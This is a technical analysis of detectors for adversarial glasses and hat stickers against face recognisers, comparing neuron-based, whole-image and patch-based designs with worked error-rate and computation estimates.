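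They first looked for the neurons (individual values inside the recogniser) that respond to each facial feature. For the nose, they replaced the nose in one photo with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed a lot. They then copied the original nose onto other faces and noted which neurons stayed much the same. A neuron had to pass both tests, and the final list was chosen by majority vote over ten photos. For each feature, fewer than 20 of the 64 to 4,096 neurons in each layer qualified.

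The detector runs the picture through the recogniser twice, once normally and once with those neurons strengthened and many of the others weakened. If the two runs name different people, it rejects the picture. The formula for strengthening a neuron with value $v$ is

$$v'=1.15\,v+\left(1-e^{-(v-\min)/(\beta\sigma)}\right)v$$

where $\min$ and $\sigma$ are the lowest value and the standard deviation, and $\beta$ is a setting. For a neuron three standard deviations above the lowest value, a $\beta$ of 60 multiplies $v$ by 1.20, and a $\beta$ of 5 multiplies it by 1.60. A smaller $\beta$ therefore changes the recogniser more.

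Tao and colleagues report that with $\beta$ at 60 they detected 85% of adversarial glasses, for each of two ways of choosing the person to impersonate. They also rejected 9.91% of ordinary pictures in one set, the rate that Xie and colleagues quote in their introduction, and 8.97% in a second set of 1,000 photos. Each glasses test used 100 attacks, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 91%. Glasses were the hardest of their seven attacks to detect, possibly because the frames surround the eyes, so strengthening the neurons for the eyes may also strengthen part of the attack. A variant that chose neurons by the first test alone detected 97% of the glasses, but it rejected 20.41% of ordinary pictures.

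Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, then defeated the detector completely with faint digital perturbations, even though he did not design the attack to evade it. He did not test glasses, but Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, had trouble reproducing the result for glasses. When they reran the original code with $\beta$ at 60, it caught only 36% and 44% of the glasses for the two ways of choosing the target. They could reproduce the 85% only by changing $\beta$ to 19 for one and 16.5 for the other. Other attacks needed different values again, and an operator can't know in advance which attack to tune for.

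The operator also can't simply choose a very low $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 5, Ma and Ye caught all 1,320 digital perturbations that had fooled the recogniser, but the detector also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 pictures that the recogniser had identified correctly. Those pictures were failed attacks, not untouched photos, so the false-rejection rate for ordinary users might be lower, but a detector this sensitive would probably be unusable.

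## Detectors that judge nine patches separately

Xie and colleagues built their patch detectors on the same networks as Basic, but these detectors take nine pieces of the face as input instead of the whole face. They estimate the probability of attack for each piece and reject the picture if any piece is suspicious. One version cuts every face along the same lines, while the other picks new lines each time.

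### Where the cuts fall

Both versions start from the aligned face, which has a width $W$ and height $H$ of 224 pixels. The even version cuts the face at one third and two thirds of each side, which gives nine patches of about 75 by 75 pixels.

The random version draws two points, $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$, and cuts along the vertical and horizontal lines through them. Xie and colleagues let each line move by up to a sixth of the picture on either side of its even position:

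$$x_1\in\left[\tfrac{W}{3}-\tfrac{W}{6},\ \tfrac{W}{3}+\tfrac{W}{6}\right],\qquad x_2\in\left(\tfrac{2W}{3}-\tfrac{W}{6},\ \tfrac{2W}{3}+\tfrac{W}{6}\right]$$

The ranges for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the same with $H$ in place of $W$. In pixels, the first line falls between 37 and 112 and the second between 112 and 187. If the lines fall on whole pixels, there are about 31 million ways to cut a picture.

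The detector picks new random cutting points at every training step and whenever it inspects a picture. An attacker who knows that a detector uses an even grid also knows which pixels will share a patch, but with random cuts, even someone who has stolen the detector can't know this in advance. Xie and colleagues took the idea from earlier research in which random defences resisted attacks better than fixed ones.

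The detector then enlarges each patch to 224 by 224 pixels, whatever its shape. An even patch grows threefold in each direction. Enlarging only fills in values between the existing pixels, so it adds no detail. The same network scores all nine patches, and its input doesn't include which part of the face a patch came from.

### How a patch gets its label

A patch detector needs a label for each patch, whereas Basic needs only one per image. An adversarial accessory leaves most of the face unchanged, so labeling every patch as an attack would train the network to reject patches of ordinary face, such as a bare chin.

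Xie and colleagues therefore count the attacked pixels in each patch, meaning those covered by the accessory. If a patch contains $n$ of them, its label is

$$y=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n>800\\[2pt] n/d & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Every patch of an ordinary face has the label 0. The threshold of 800 pixels is 1.6% of the whole picture, or about 14% of an even patch. The natural choice for the divisor $d$ is also 800, because the label then rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The example below assumes this value. If $d$ were the area of the patch, the label of an even patch would rise gradually to 0.14 and then jump to 1 with the next pixel.

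A fractional label works in training much like a whole one. The cross-entropy loss for a patch labelled 0.36 is lowest when the network outputs 0.36, so training moves the output towards that value. A patch with only a few attacked pixels should then get a low score instead of a score near 1.

Xie and colleagues train the network on only six of the nine patches from each picture. They pick the six at random from an ordinary face and take the six with the highest labels from an attacked one. They don't explain either choice, but the likely purpose is balance. If an accessory touches three patches, training on all nine would give the network two clean patches for every attacked one, while the top six contain three of each. Taking six from ordinary faces as well means that every picture contributes the same number of patches. A new picture has no labels, so the detector scores all nine of its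 patches.

### One pair of glasses, cut twice

Suppose the glasses consist of two rectangular rims, each 70 pixels wide, 50 high and 7 thick, joined by a bridge of 20 by 14 pixels. They cover 3,248 pixels, or 6.5% of the picture, the same share as the glasses of 2016. They are centered horizontally, with the top of the rims 80 pixels and the top of the bridge 90 pixels below the picture's upper edge.

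An even cut at 75 and 149 pixels leaves the glasses entirely in the middle row. The random cut might place vertical lines at 60 and 130 pixels and horizontal lines at 100 and 160. The upper horizontal line would then run through both lenses.

| Patch | Even cut: attacked pixels | Label | Random cut: attacked pixels | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0 | 287 | 0.36 |
| Top middle | 0 | 0 | 732 | 0.92 |
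| Top right | 0 | 0 | 525 | 0.66 |
| Middle left | 854 | 1 | 357 | 0.45 |
| Centre | 1,540 | 1 | 752 | 0.94 |
| Middle right | 854 | 1 | 595 | 0.74 |
| Bottom row, each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The even cut produces three patches with the full label of 1, and training fills the other three places with clean patches. The random cut spreads the same glasses over six patches, all with labels below 1.

A network that reproduced these labels perfectly would still detect the glasses after the random cut. With a probability threshold of 0.5, it would flag four of the six patches and pass the two with labels of 0.36 and 0.45. If Xie and colleagues had divided by the area of each patch, no label in the random cut would exceed 0.18, and the network would learn to treat this picture as harmless.

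The number of patches these glasses appear in depends on the random cut. If every cut position in the ranges is equally likely, they appear in three patches about 43% of the time, in six about 46%, and in all nine about 10%.

### Slivers

The random ranges for the two lines are flawed because they meet at the centre of the picture. The first vertical line can fall at 112 pixels and the second at 113, which leaves a middle column one pixel wide. At the other extreme, the centre patch can be 149 pixels on each side and cover 44% of the face.

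Very thin strips are uncommon but not rare. The width of the middle column is the sum of two distances from the centre, each between 0 and about 75 pixels. If all positions are equally likely, the chance that the width is below some value $t$, for $t$ up to 75, is

$$P(\text{width}<t)\approx\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{75}\right)^2$$

The chance of a strip narrower than a quarter of the even width, or about 19 pixels, is one in 32. The chance is the same for the middle row, so about 6% of cuts produce at least one such strip.

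Enlarging a patch 75 pixels wide and 10 high stretches it to 3 times its original width and 22 times its original height, which turns an eye into vertical streaks. The patch also has only 750 pixels, so its label could not reach 1 even if the accessory covered all of it.

Thin strips probably cause few missed attacks, because the neighbouring patches contain whatever part of the accessory lies outside the strip. False alarms on ordinary faces seem a bigger risk, since the network rarely sees such strips in training. But the random-patch detectors built on ResNet-18 and VGG-11 rejected none of the 526 ordinary test faces, even though about 32 of them should get a thin strip on any one run. Thin strips may explain some of the rejections by the MobileNet version, which varied in number between experiments.

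Halving how far each line can move would easily fix the flaw. Every strip would be at least 37 pixels wide, and there would still be about two million ways to cut the image.

### Patches before adversarial accessories

Researchers were already using patches to detect printed photos and replayed videos, though for different reasons. In *Face Anti-Spoofing Using Patch and Depth-Based CNNs* (2017), Atoum, Liu and colleagues trained a network on patches of 96 by 96 pixels, ten from random places on each face. They combined its score with the score from a second network that estimated whether the face was flat.

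A later chapter from the same group, *Presentation Attack Detection for Face in Mobile Phones* (Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues, 2019), gives three reasons for using patches. One of the group's datasets had only 20 people in its training set, and cutting up the pictures gave the network more examples. Patches also avoid the need to resize the face, which can blur the fine traces that a printer or screen leaves. And a network that may receive any part of the face has to learn to detect those traces everywhere. Kantarcı, Dertli and Ekenel (2021), in *Shuffled Patch-Wise Supervision for Presentation Attack Detection*, used patches because detectors that were nearly perfect on one dataset often failed on another.

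Xie and colleagues acknowledge this work and say that its purpose was to use local features, while theirs is to break up an attack. The more important difference is where the evidence lies. A printed photo is paper all over, so Liu and colleagues could give every patch the label of the whole picture and average the scores. In *PatchNet*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise the camera and the material from a patch. According to the paper's supplement, a single patch from the centre of the face was enough to compete with the best methods of the time. That patch would be a poor place to look for a hat sticker, which leaves the centre of the face untouched.

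Xie and colleagues' design also lacks the advantage of avoiding resizing, because it cuts the face into patches after reducing it to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes any finer detail in the camera's picture. *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (2026) describes a disguise makeup detector that keeps this detail. The detector cuts seven regions, such as the nose and each eye, out of the face at its original resolution, and a separate network judges the full face. An accessory detector could cut patches from the original picture in the same way, and its enlarged patches would then contain detail that Basic's input lacks.

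De Souza, Papa and Marana (2018) argue in *On the Learning of Deep Local Features for Robust Face Spoofing Detection* that a network trained on patches mixed from all over the face can learn the obvious differences between an eye and a cheek instead of the faint signs of a fake. They cut each face into nine fixed squares and trained a separate small network on each square. They then joined the nine networks into one large network and trained it on whole faces, so the finished detector doesn't use patches.

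The results were mixed. On a small set of photographs, the network had an equal error rate of 14.1% with this training, compared with 23.1% when trained only on whole faces. On two larger sets of videos, both kinds of training gave the same equal error rate, 0.33% on the first set and 4.44% on the second. On the first set, the half-total error rate was worse with patches, at 2.5% against 1.75%. The clearest gain was in training speed. On the second set, the large network reached its best result after 9,800 training steps instead of 80,900.

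Their worry applies to Xie and colleagues' detector in a slightly different form. If the glasses sit as in the example and the hat stickers stay on the forehead, an evenly cut chin patch never has a label above 0, while patches with eyes often have a label of 1. The network's input doesn't include a patch's position, but the network can recognise a chin, so it could learn to classify chins as safe whatever is stuck to them.

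Using nine separate networks would make this worse. When the attacks are printed photos, each network gets real and fake examples of its own region, but glasses and hats don't cover the chin, so the chin network would have no attacks to learn from. A single shared network could at least learn a pattern on the forehead and detect it lower on the face.

### The case for cutting

Xie and colleagues give three arguments for using patches but test none of them separately. Their experiments compare complete detectors, so the results can support the design as a whole but don't show which arguments are right.

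Six of the nine patches in the even example contain no attacked pixels, so it is wrong to argue that the attacked area in every patch is big enough to detect. In the other three, the glasses fill 15% of each side patch and 28% of the centre one. But Basic hardly needed the attacked area to fill such a large share of the image to detect familiar accessories.

Enlarging the patches gives the network a finer grid. In an enlarged even patch, each of ResNet-18's 49 final cells corresponds to about 11 by 11 pixels of the original picture instead of 32 by 32, so the nine patches together have 441 cells for the face, compared with 49 in Basic. Enlarging the whole face to 672 by 672 pixels would produce an equally fine grid without cutting, for roughly the same amount of computation, but Xie and colleagues didn't try this.

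They also argue that an attack on the whole image "loses its aggressivity" when the detector cuts the image into patches. It is hard to see how this helps against an attacker who is unaware of the detector, since the face recogniser still receives the whole image. Cutting could weaken the attack pattern only if the attacker had also designed it to fool a detector that judges the whole face.

Xie and colleagues could have tested that directly by running the 2,104 attacks they designed to fool both Basic and the recogniser through the patch detectors. If cutting breaks up the pattern, the patch detectors should catch far more of these attacks than another version of Basic does. Instead, they tested each set of attacks only on detectors that inspect images in the same way as the one it was designed to fool. They left out the case in which the attacker prepares for the wrong kind of detector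 because they considered it rare in practice. It may be rare, but testing it would have isolated the effect of cutting.

They say the main reason is that an attacker must fool all the patches at once. But the attacker needs to fool only the patches that contain part of the accessory, because the rest show ordinary face. In the even example, that is three of the nine patches. Even if the attacker had an independent 50% chance of fooling each patch, the chance of success would be one in eight for three patches, compared with one in 512 for nine. Xie and colleagues measure how well patch detectors perform against attackers who know the design, which is the closest they come to testing any of the three arguments.

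Patch detectors have two other advantages over Basic that Xie and colleagues don't mention among their reasons. Their training labels mark which parts of a picture are attacked, and Basic never gets this information. They also train on about 55,000 patches per pass instead of 9,170 pictures, and when the cuts are random, the patches are different on every pass. Some or all of the benefit could come from this better training data. Training a whole-image detector on randomly cropped and stretched faces would have been an easy way to check at least part of this.

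## Combining patch verdicts, and what this costs

A patch detector gives each picture nine scores, which the system must combine into one decision. Xie and colleagues' detectors reject a picture if even one patch is suspicious.

### Nine chances to be wrong

Suppose the detector wrongly flags an ordinary patch with probability $p$, and its errors on the nine patches are independent. An ordinary face gets through only if all nine patches pass, so the false-rejection rate is

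$$\mathrm{FRR}=1-(1-p)^9$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, the detector rejects 0.90% of ordinary faces, almost nine times $p$. An operator who can accept a false-rejection rate of 1% needs a $p$ of about 0.11%.

In return, the detector gets several chances to catch an attack. If an accessory touches $k$ patches and the detector misses each of them with probability $m$, the attack gets through with probability

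$$\mathrm{FAR}=m^k$$

The example glasses touch three patches when the cut is even. If the detector misses 10% of attacked patches, it misses only 0.1% of these attacks. (The true figure is slightly lower, because a false alarm on a clean patch also stops the attack.)

Spreading the accessory over more patches doesn't necessarily help, because each patch then contains a smaller piece that is easier to miss. The random cut in the earlier example spread the glasses over six patches. If the detector misses 10% of large pieces, six small pieces are better than three large ones only if it misses fewer than 32% of the small ones.

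### When the errors go together

Neither formula is reliable here, because the same network scores nine patches of the same face, so its errors tend to occur together. Poor lighting, for example, affects many patches at once.

For ordinary users, this makes the formula too pessimistic. The false-rejection rate would be $p$ if every false alarm affected all nine patches of a face together, and $9p$ if no two false alarms ever fell on the same face. With a $p$ of 0.1%, the true rate is between 0.1% and 0.9%, and assuming independence gives almost 0.9%.

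For attacks, the formula is too optimistic. Suppose that one attack in 20 uses colours the network has never encountered, so that it misses 80% of those patches, while it misses only 6.3% of patches from the other attacks. The average is still 10%. But the share of attacks that get through with three patches is

$$0.05\times 0.8^3+0.95\times 0.063^3\approx 2.6\%$$

which is 26 times the 0.1% that independence predicts. Six patches would only bring it down to 1.3%, whereas the formula promises one in a million.

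Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated ...*, examined the same problem in self-driving cars, where engineers hope that several networks will rarely all miss the same pedestrian. If two networks each fail with probability $m$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, both fail with probability

$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

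In tests on handwritten letters and small photographs, the correlation between two networks' errors was between 0.57 and 0.74. With a correlation of 0.6 and a miss rate of 10% each, both networks fail together 6.4% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation somewhat, but changing the design or the starting weights made almost no difference.

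These correlations can't be applied directly to patches. Gottschalk and colleagues gave both networks the same picture, while patches show different parts of a face, so errors on different patches should be less alike. When the two networks instead saw different views of a three-dimensional digit, the correlations fell, but not enough to give the full benefit of independence. On the other hand, the patch detector uses a single network, so it lacks even the small differences between two separately trained networks. Xie and colleagues don't report scores for individual patches, so the correlation between patches is unknown. An attacker who knows the detector can also try to make it miss all the affected patches at once.

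### Other rules for the same nine scores

Suppose a picture has one patch that scores 0.92, one that scores 0.30 and seven that score 0.02. The cause might be a small adversarial sticker or an ordinary hair clip. The table shows the results of applying four rules to these scores, with a threshold of 0.5. It also shows the results for the randomly cut glasses from the earlier example, assuming that the network's scores match the labels exactly (0.36, 0.92, 0.66, 0.45, 0.94, 0.74 and three zeros).

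| Rule | Sticker or hair clip | Glasses, random cut |
|---|---|---|
| At least one suspicious patch | Reject | Reject (four patches) |
| Highest score | Reject (0.92) | Reject (0.94) |
| At least two suspicious patches | Accept | Reject |
| Average score | Accept (0.15) | Accept (0.45) |

The highest-score rule always gives the same verdict as Xie and colleagues' rule at the same threshold. But it also gives each picture a single score, which they could have used to plot both error rates over all thresholds and compare the patch detectors fairly with Basic.

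Requiring two suspicious patches protects the person with the hair clip. If errors are independent, the false-rejection rate is roughly $36p^2$, or 0.0036% at a $p$ of 0.1%, about 250 times lower than with the one-patch rule. But the miss rate for an attack touching three patches rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, and an accessory that fits inside one patch nearly always gets through. A square sticker with the same area as the example glasses could fit, since it would be 57 pixels wide and an evenly sized patch is about 75.

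The two-patch rule might still be better against glasses, which always cross several patches. At a false-rejection rate of 1%, it allows a $p$ of about 1.7%, compared with 0.11% for the one-patch rule, so the operator could lower the score threshold and miss fewer patches. Xie and colleagues report results only for the one-patch rule.

Averaging works worst for small accessories. With the even cut, a perfect network gives the glasses three scores of 1 and six of 0, for an average of 0.33, so a threshold of 0.5 misses them. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would catch both pictures in the table, but it would also reject a face whose grainy lighting gives every patch a score of 0.16.

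Detectors of edited photographs face the same choice, since the edited area is often small. In *MVSS-Net*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a network that scores every pixel and then combines the scores. Using a form of averaging instead of the highest score cut the share of edited pictures it caught from 79.7% to 63.1%, at a fixed threshold of 0.5. They also point out that the highest score ignores how many pixels look suspicious and whether they are close together, even though scattered responses are more likely to be noise. Their final version, which takes position into account, had the best overall score. A patch detector could do something similar by requiring two neighbouring patches to look suspicious, but it would miss a sticker inside one patch.

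A network can also learn how to combine the patches. *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* does this for seven facial regions. Its detector rejected 15.06% of ordinary faces with a majority vote and 13.01% with learned weights, and missed 6.98% of attacks with either method. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 146 ordinary faces, so the improvement would be only three faces. A majority vote would be a poor choice for accessories anyway, because glasses may cover only three patches when the image is divided evenly into nine.

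### The measured cost to ordinary users

Xie and colleagues' results show little sign of a ninefold increase in false rejections. These are the numbers of ordinary faces that each detector rejected out of 526:

| Network | Whole image | Even patches | Random patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3-small | 0 | 2 | 3, then 7 |
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inception-v3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
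| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 or 7 |

If the networks flagged ordinary patches as often as they flag ordinary whole faces, and independently, each patch design would have rejected about 27 faces. So the networks must be much more accurate on ordinary patches, probably because most patches are easy to classify. For example, no accessory in the training set covers the chin, so a chin patch is unlikely to cause a false alarm. Only three or six of the nine patches may carry a real risk of one. But the counts are so small that the patch designs could have twice the false-rejection rate of the whole-image design without the test revealing it.

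MobileNet is the exception, since both of its patch versions rejected more people than its whole-image version did. The random-patch version also gave different counts in two experiments. An operator who chooses MobileNet because it needs little compute should therefore expect patches to increase false rejections.

New random cuts on each run could easily explain the change from three to seven, since Xie and colleagues say they train each model only once. If each of the ten rejections was equally likely to fall in either run, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time. The other random-patch detectors that appear in more than one experiment rejected nobody in any of them. A retrained network or a changed threshold could also have caused the change. Running the detector several times on the same 526 pictures and listing the rejected faces would show whether the cuts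 were responsible.

### Trying twice

The list of rejected faces would also show whether trying again helps. Across the two MobileNet runs, the detector rejected 10 pictures in 1,052 attempts, or 0.95%. If rejections depend only on unlucky cuts, everyone has the same 0.95% chance of rejection each time, and only about one person in 11,000 fails twice in a row. If instead the detector rejects ten of the 526 people half the time, because of their faces or glasses, and never rejects anyone else, the average is the same, but one person in 210 fails twice, always one of those ten.

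Attackers can try again too. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a random detector catches a particular attack with probability $c$ each time, the chance that it gets through at least once in $N$ attempts is

$$1-c^N$$

At a 99% detection rate, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an even chance in 69. A detector with fixed cuts always returns the same result for the same picture, so resubmitting it doesn't improve the attacker's chances.

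Lucas and colleagues tested this on a classifier that adds random noise to copies of a picture and takes a vote. Even with 100 copies per vote, repeated attempts lowered its accuracy below that of a version that always used the same noise. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible. Two of the three random defences they studied were about as robust to fully informed attackers when the noise was fixed. The third's accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% with fixed noise, but alternating between just three noise patterns restored it.

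The case against random cuts is weaker at a camera than in these tests. Lucas and colleagues' attacker submits an identical file each time, which a person wearing printed glasses can't do. Their head moves and the light changes, so their chance of getting past even a detector with fixed cuts varies slightly between attempts. Limiting the number of attempts, as phones do with passcodes, gives an attacker fewer chances to benefit from either random cuts or changes in pose and light. It also makes repeated false rejections more of a nuisance for the unlucky ten.

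### Nine passes instead of one

Because the detector enlarges every patch to 224 by 224 pixels, scoring nine patches takes nine times as many operations as scoring the whole face. One pass through MobileNet-v3-small takes 56 million multiply-adds, according to *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), far fewer than one through ResNet-18. Smaller patches would be much cheaper with either network:

| Input | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-v3-small |
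|---|---|---|
| Whole face, 224 × 224 | 1.8 billion | 56 million |
| Nine patches, each 224 × 224 | 16.2 billion | 504 million |
| Nine patches, each 96 × 96 | About 3 billion | 108 million |

The choice of network affects the amount of computation more than the choice between one pass and nine. Nine passes through MobileNet take less than a third of the operations of one pass through ResNet-18. On a first-generation Pixel phone, one MobileNet pass took 15.8 milliseconds, so nine in a row would take about 142 milliseconds, which is probably acceptable for unlocking a phone. Nine ResNet-18 passes are harder to justify because they take about twice as many operations as one pass through He and colleagues' ResNet-101, so the detector could need more computation than the recogniser it protects.

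Most of the extra computation comes from enlarging the patches. Nine equal patches together contain the same pixels as the whole face, but enlarging them produces nine times as many. A patch would keep all its original detail at 96 by 96 pixels. At that size, a MobileNet pass takes 12 million operations and 4.4 milliseconds on the same phone, so nine passes would take about 40 milliseconds. The network would lose the finer grid that enlargement provides, but Xie and colleagues did not test whether it needs that grid.

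Operation counts are only a rough guide to running time. In tests on an Nvidia 3090 graphics card, *backbone benchmark* (2024) found that running time did not follow operation counts. It recommends MobileNet-v3-small for 32-bit calculations but ResNet-18 or Fast-SCNN for 16-bit and 8-bit ones, although ResNet-18 needs 32 times as many operations as MobileNet.

Batching can also shorten the wait. The detector sends all nine patches through the network together, which takes the same number of operations but lets a graphics card work on them in parallel. A card with spare capacity may take much less than nine times as long as it would for one patch. Batching helps less on a single phone processor core, and may not help at all on a busy server that already batches pictures from many users.

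The one-patch rule lets the detector stop at the first suspicious patch, but this saves little work overall because nearly all faces are ordinary, and an ordinary face has to pass all nine checks. Since attacks are rare, rejecting them early also saves the recogniser little work. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) describes this saving as an advantage of placing the detector first, with a longer wait at each attempt as the drawback. An operator with enough hardware could run the detector and the recogniser at the same time and ignore the match if the detector rejects the picture.

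A fully convolutional network can also produce many local scores in one pass over the whole face, because its output is a grid with a score for each cell. Deb and Jain built a face detector of this kind that produces 256 scores in under 4 milliseconds on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, then averages them. A patch detector could take the highest score instead.

The usual argument for a single pass doesn't apply to Xie and colleagues' nine patches, because they don't overlap and there is almost no repeated work to save. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Dense Semantic Labelling of High-Resolution Aerial Imagery* (2016) calls separate patches wasteful because the network repeats work on neighbouring ones, and *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014) finds a single pass much more efficient when the areas overlap significantly. With Xie and colleagues' patches, a single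 pass takes less computation only if the face is enlarged less than the patches.

Running the network once over the whole picture also changes what the detector does. *Self-supervised Learning with Fully Convolutional Networks* (2020) notes that in common networks the receptive fields of neighbouring cells overlap heavily. In ResNet-18 they are wider than the whole face, so a pattern on the glasses could influence the score of a cell at the chin. This can't happen when the picture is cut into separate patches. The network would need much smaller receptive fields to keep the scores separate in a single pass.

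## Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar accessories

Scoring nine patches is worth the extra computation only if it catches attacks that a single pass would miss. When the attacker was unaware of the detector, Xie and colleagues found almost no benefit for the kinds of pattern in the training set, but a clear benefit for hat stickers computed against a different recogniser. However, their tests provide only limited evidence about unfamiliar accessories, and none used a real object.

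### New faces, same accessories

These tests use VGGFace, a public collection with 1,000 photos of each of 2,622 people. Xie and colleagues thought 2.6 million photos were too many for their purpose, so they kept one per person. They split these 7:1:2 into 1,834 faces for training, 262 for validation (checking a network during development) and 526 for testing.

Each person has only one photo, so nobody appears in both the training and test sets, and a detector can't score well by memorising faces. The accessories vary far less than the faces. Xie and colleagues computed a new pattern for every face, but always by the same method, and pasted it into one of the same two areas. In the main test they also used the same recogniser as in training, a 101-layer version of ArcFace. "Familiar" attacks are therefore new patterns of a known kind on new people.

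This test covered nine detectors: the whole-image, even-patch and random-patch designs, each built on MobileNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11. Each detector classified 1,052 adversarial hats and 1,052 adversarial pairs of glasses. Only two of the 18,936 classifications were wrong, both of them hats that the whole-image VGG-11 detector missed.

Using patches can improve accuracy very little here. An operator who expected only these attacks should choose the whole-image MobileNet detector, which made no mistakes on ordinary or attacked pictures and needs the least computation of the nine detectors.

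### Patterns computed against another recogniser

An attacker may not know which recogniser the operator uses, and the operator may later install a different one. Xie and colleagues therefore ran their ResNet-18 detectors, without retraining, on accessories computed against two other recognisers, a 50-layer version of ArcFace and MobileFaceNet (a compact network for phones). Only the patterns changed, not the objects or their positions.

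| Recogniser the attack was computed against | Hats missed, whole image | Glasses missed, whole image | Attacks missed, either patch detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, 101 layers (as in training) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 3.14% | 0% | 0% |
| MobileFaceNet | 16.16% | 0% | 0% |

Each test had 1,052 hats, and the whole-image detector missed 33 in the first and 170 in the second, a difference too large to be due to chance. The patch detectors did better without falsely rejecting any ordinary faces, while the whole-image detector rejected one.

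This is the best evidence for patch-based detection against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, but it comes from one network, trained once per design, and MobileNet might have behaved differently. The whole-image detector might also have caught most of the 170 hats at a lower threshold. Xie and colleagues did not try the obvious fix of training the whole-image detector on attacks computed against several recognisers.

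Oddly, every accessory the detector missed was a hat. This may be because fringes, caps and shadows make foreheads vary more than eyes in ordinary photos, so the detector requires a stronger signal before it flags something on the forehead.

How much the 170 misses matter depends on which recogniser is used with the detector. The missed patterns were made to fool MobileFaceNet. An operator who still uses the 101-layer ArcFace may be safer than one who has switched to MobileFaceNet, because some of these patterns might not fool ArcFace. Xie and colleagues don't report how well the patterns transfer.

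The ResNet-18 whole-image detector missed these hats, so it can't have relied only on flagging anything pasted across the forehead, which was the concern raised earlier. The patch detectors could have, because a detector that flagged any printed sticker, including a harmless one, would score as perfectly as one that detected attacks.

### Other photos and other shapes

Xie and colleagues ran two more tests using only the random-patch MobileNet detector. Without a whole-image detector for comparison, neither test can show whether patches helped.

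The first test used one photo of each of 10,177 people from CelebA, another public collection. The detector was trained on either VGGFace or CelebA and tested on the other, using dodging attacks with hats and glasses. After training on VGGFace, it accepted 99.97% of the ordinary CelebA faces, rejecting three, and missed none of the 20,354 attacks. After training on CelebA, it accepted only 96.25% of the ordinary VGGFace faces, rejecting about 98 of the 2,622.

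A shortage of data can't explain the difference, because CelebA supplied almost four times as many training faces. Deb and Jain had a similar result with two older collections of printed photos and replayed videos. Their detector's half-total error rate was 19.9% when it was trained on one collection and tested on the other, and 41.9% when the two were swapped. They blamed the lower resolution of one collection, and a difference in resolution may also have affected the results here. The false-rejection rate of 3.75% is nearly three times the worst figure for the same design and network when both training and testing used hats and glasses on VGGFace photos. An operator should measure false rejections on pictures from their own cameras before relying on published rates.

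For the second test, Xie and colleagues trained the detector on patterns in random shapes, made by stacking triangles, rectangles, circles and other figures, then tested it on hats and glasses. It detected every attack in both collections and accepted 99.80% of ordinary faces in CelebA and 95.63% in VGGFace. The VGGFace figure corresponds to 23 rejections out of 526, compared with three and seven in the earlier runs of this design. Training on varied shapes may therefore have made the detector more likely to reject ordinary faces, at least in VGGFace.

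The experiment shows that a detector trained on random shapes can detect adversarial glasses and hats. Xie and colleagues also didn't test the reverse, which would be more useful because an operator with a detector trained on glasses and hats needs to know whether it would catch a sticker on the cheek.

### Leaving a whole kind of attack out

Deb and Jain had already set a harder test in 2020. They used SiW-M, a collection of 1,630 videos of 493 people, with 13 kinds of attack that include masks, makeup, replayed videos, paper glasses and novelty "funny eye" glasses. For each kind, they trained a detector on the other 12 and tested it on the one left out. The objects had no adversarial patterns, but people physically wore them or held them in front of a camera.

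The researchers tested whether a network should describe the face as a whole or judge it piece by piece. Their local network has five convolutional layers and turns a 256-by-256-pixel face image into a 16-by-16 grid of scores, which it averages. For the global network, they replaced the last layer with a fully connected one, which gives every feature at every position its own weight and produces a single descriptor of the face. They trained both networks on whole faces.

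| Attack left out of training | Equal error rate, global | Equal error rate, local |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed video | 12.8% | 11.2% |
| Makeup to hide identity | 44.6% | 37.6% |
| Paper glasses | 23.6% | 12.4% |

The local network did much better on paper glasses, missing about 16 of 127 videos while the global network missed about 30. On replayed video, the networks differed by fewer than two videos out of 99. This fits Deb and Jain's explanation that local scores help most when the fake covers only part of the face, because a screen leaves traces everywhere and either network can find them.

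Both of Deb and Jain's networks received the whole face, so this result does not show that patches work better than whole images. Xie and colleagues' ResNet-18 detector averages over a grid, as the local network does, so it is closer to that network than to the global one. The remaining difference is how much of the face affects each score. If Deb and Jain's local network shrinks the grid by moving its filters two pixels at a time, each score depends on a square of only 31 by 31 pixels. In ResNet-18, the receptive field (the area that can affect a score) is wider than the picture.

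VGG-11 is more like the global network because it has fully connected layers. That might explain why its whole-image version missed two familiar hats, but two misses are very little evidence.

### Training on regions of the face

Deb and Jain then added a second stage of training. They scale the local network's scores for each picture to run from 0 to 1 and mark the cells at 0.5 or above as showing signs of a fake. They then cut out random rectangles centred on the marked cells, with each side between 64 and 256 pixels long. For real faces, the rectangles come from anywhere in the picture. The network continues training on these pieces, but it receives the whole face again when it classifies a new picture.

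They compared this with training on fixed regions, again leaving out one kind of attack at a time. These are some of the equal error rates:

| Training pictures | Mean of 13 attacks | Paper glasses | Funny-eye glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 16.8% | 12.4% | 24.2% |
| Eye region | 12.3% | 14.7% | 27.2% |
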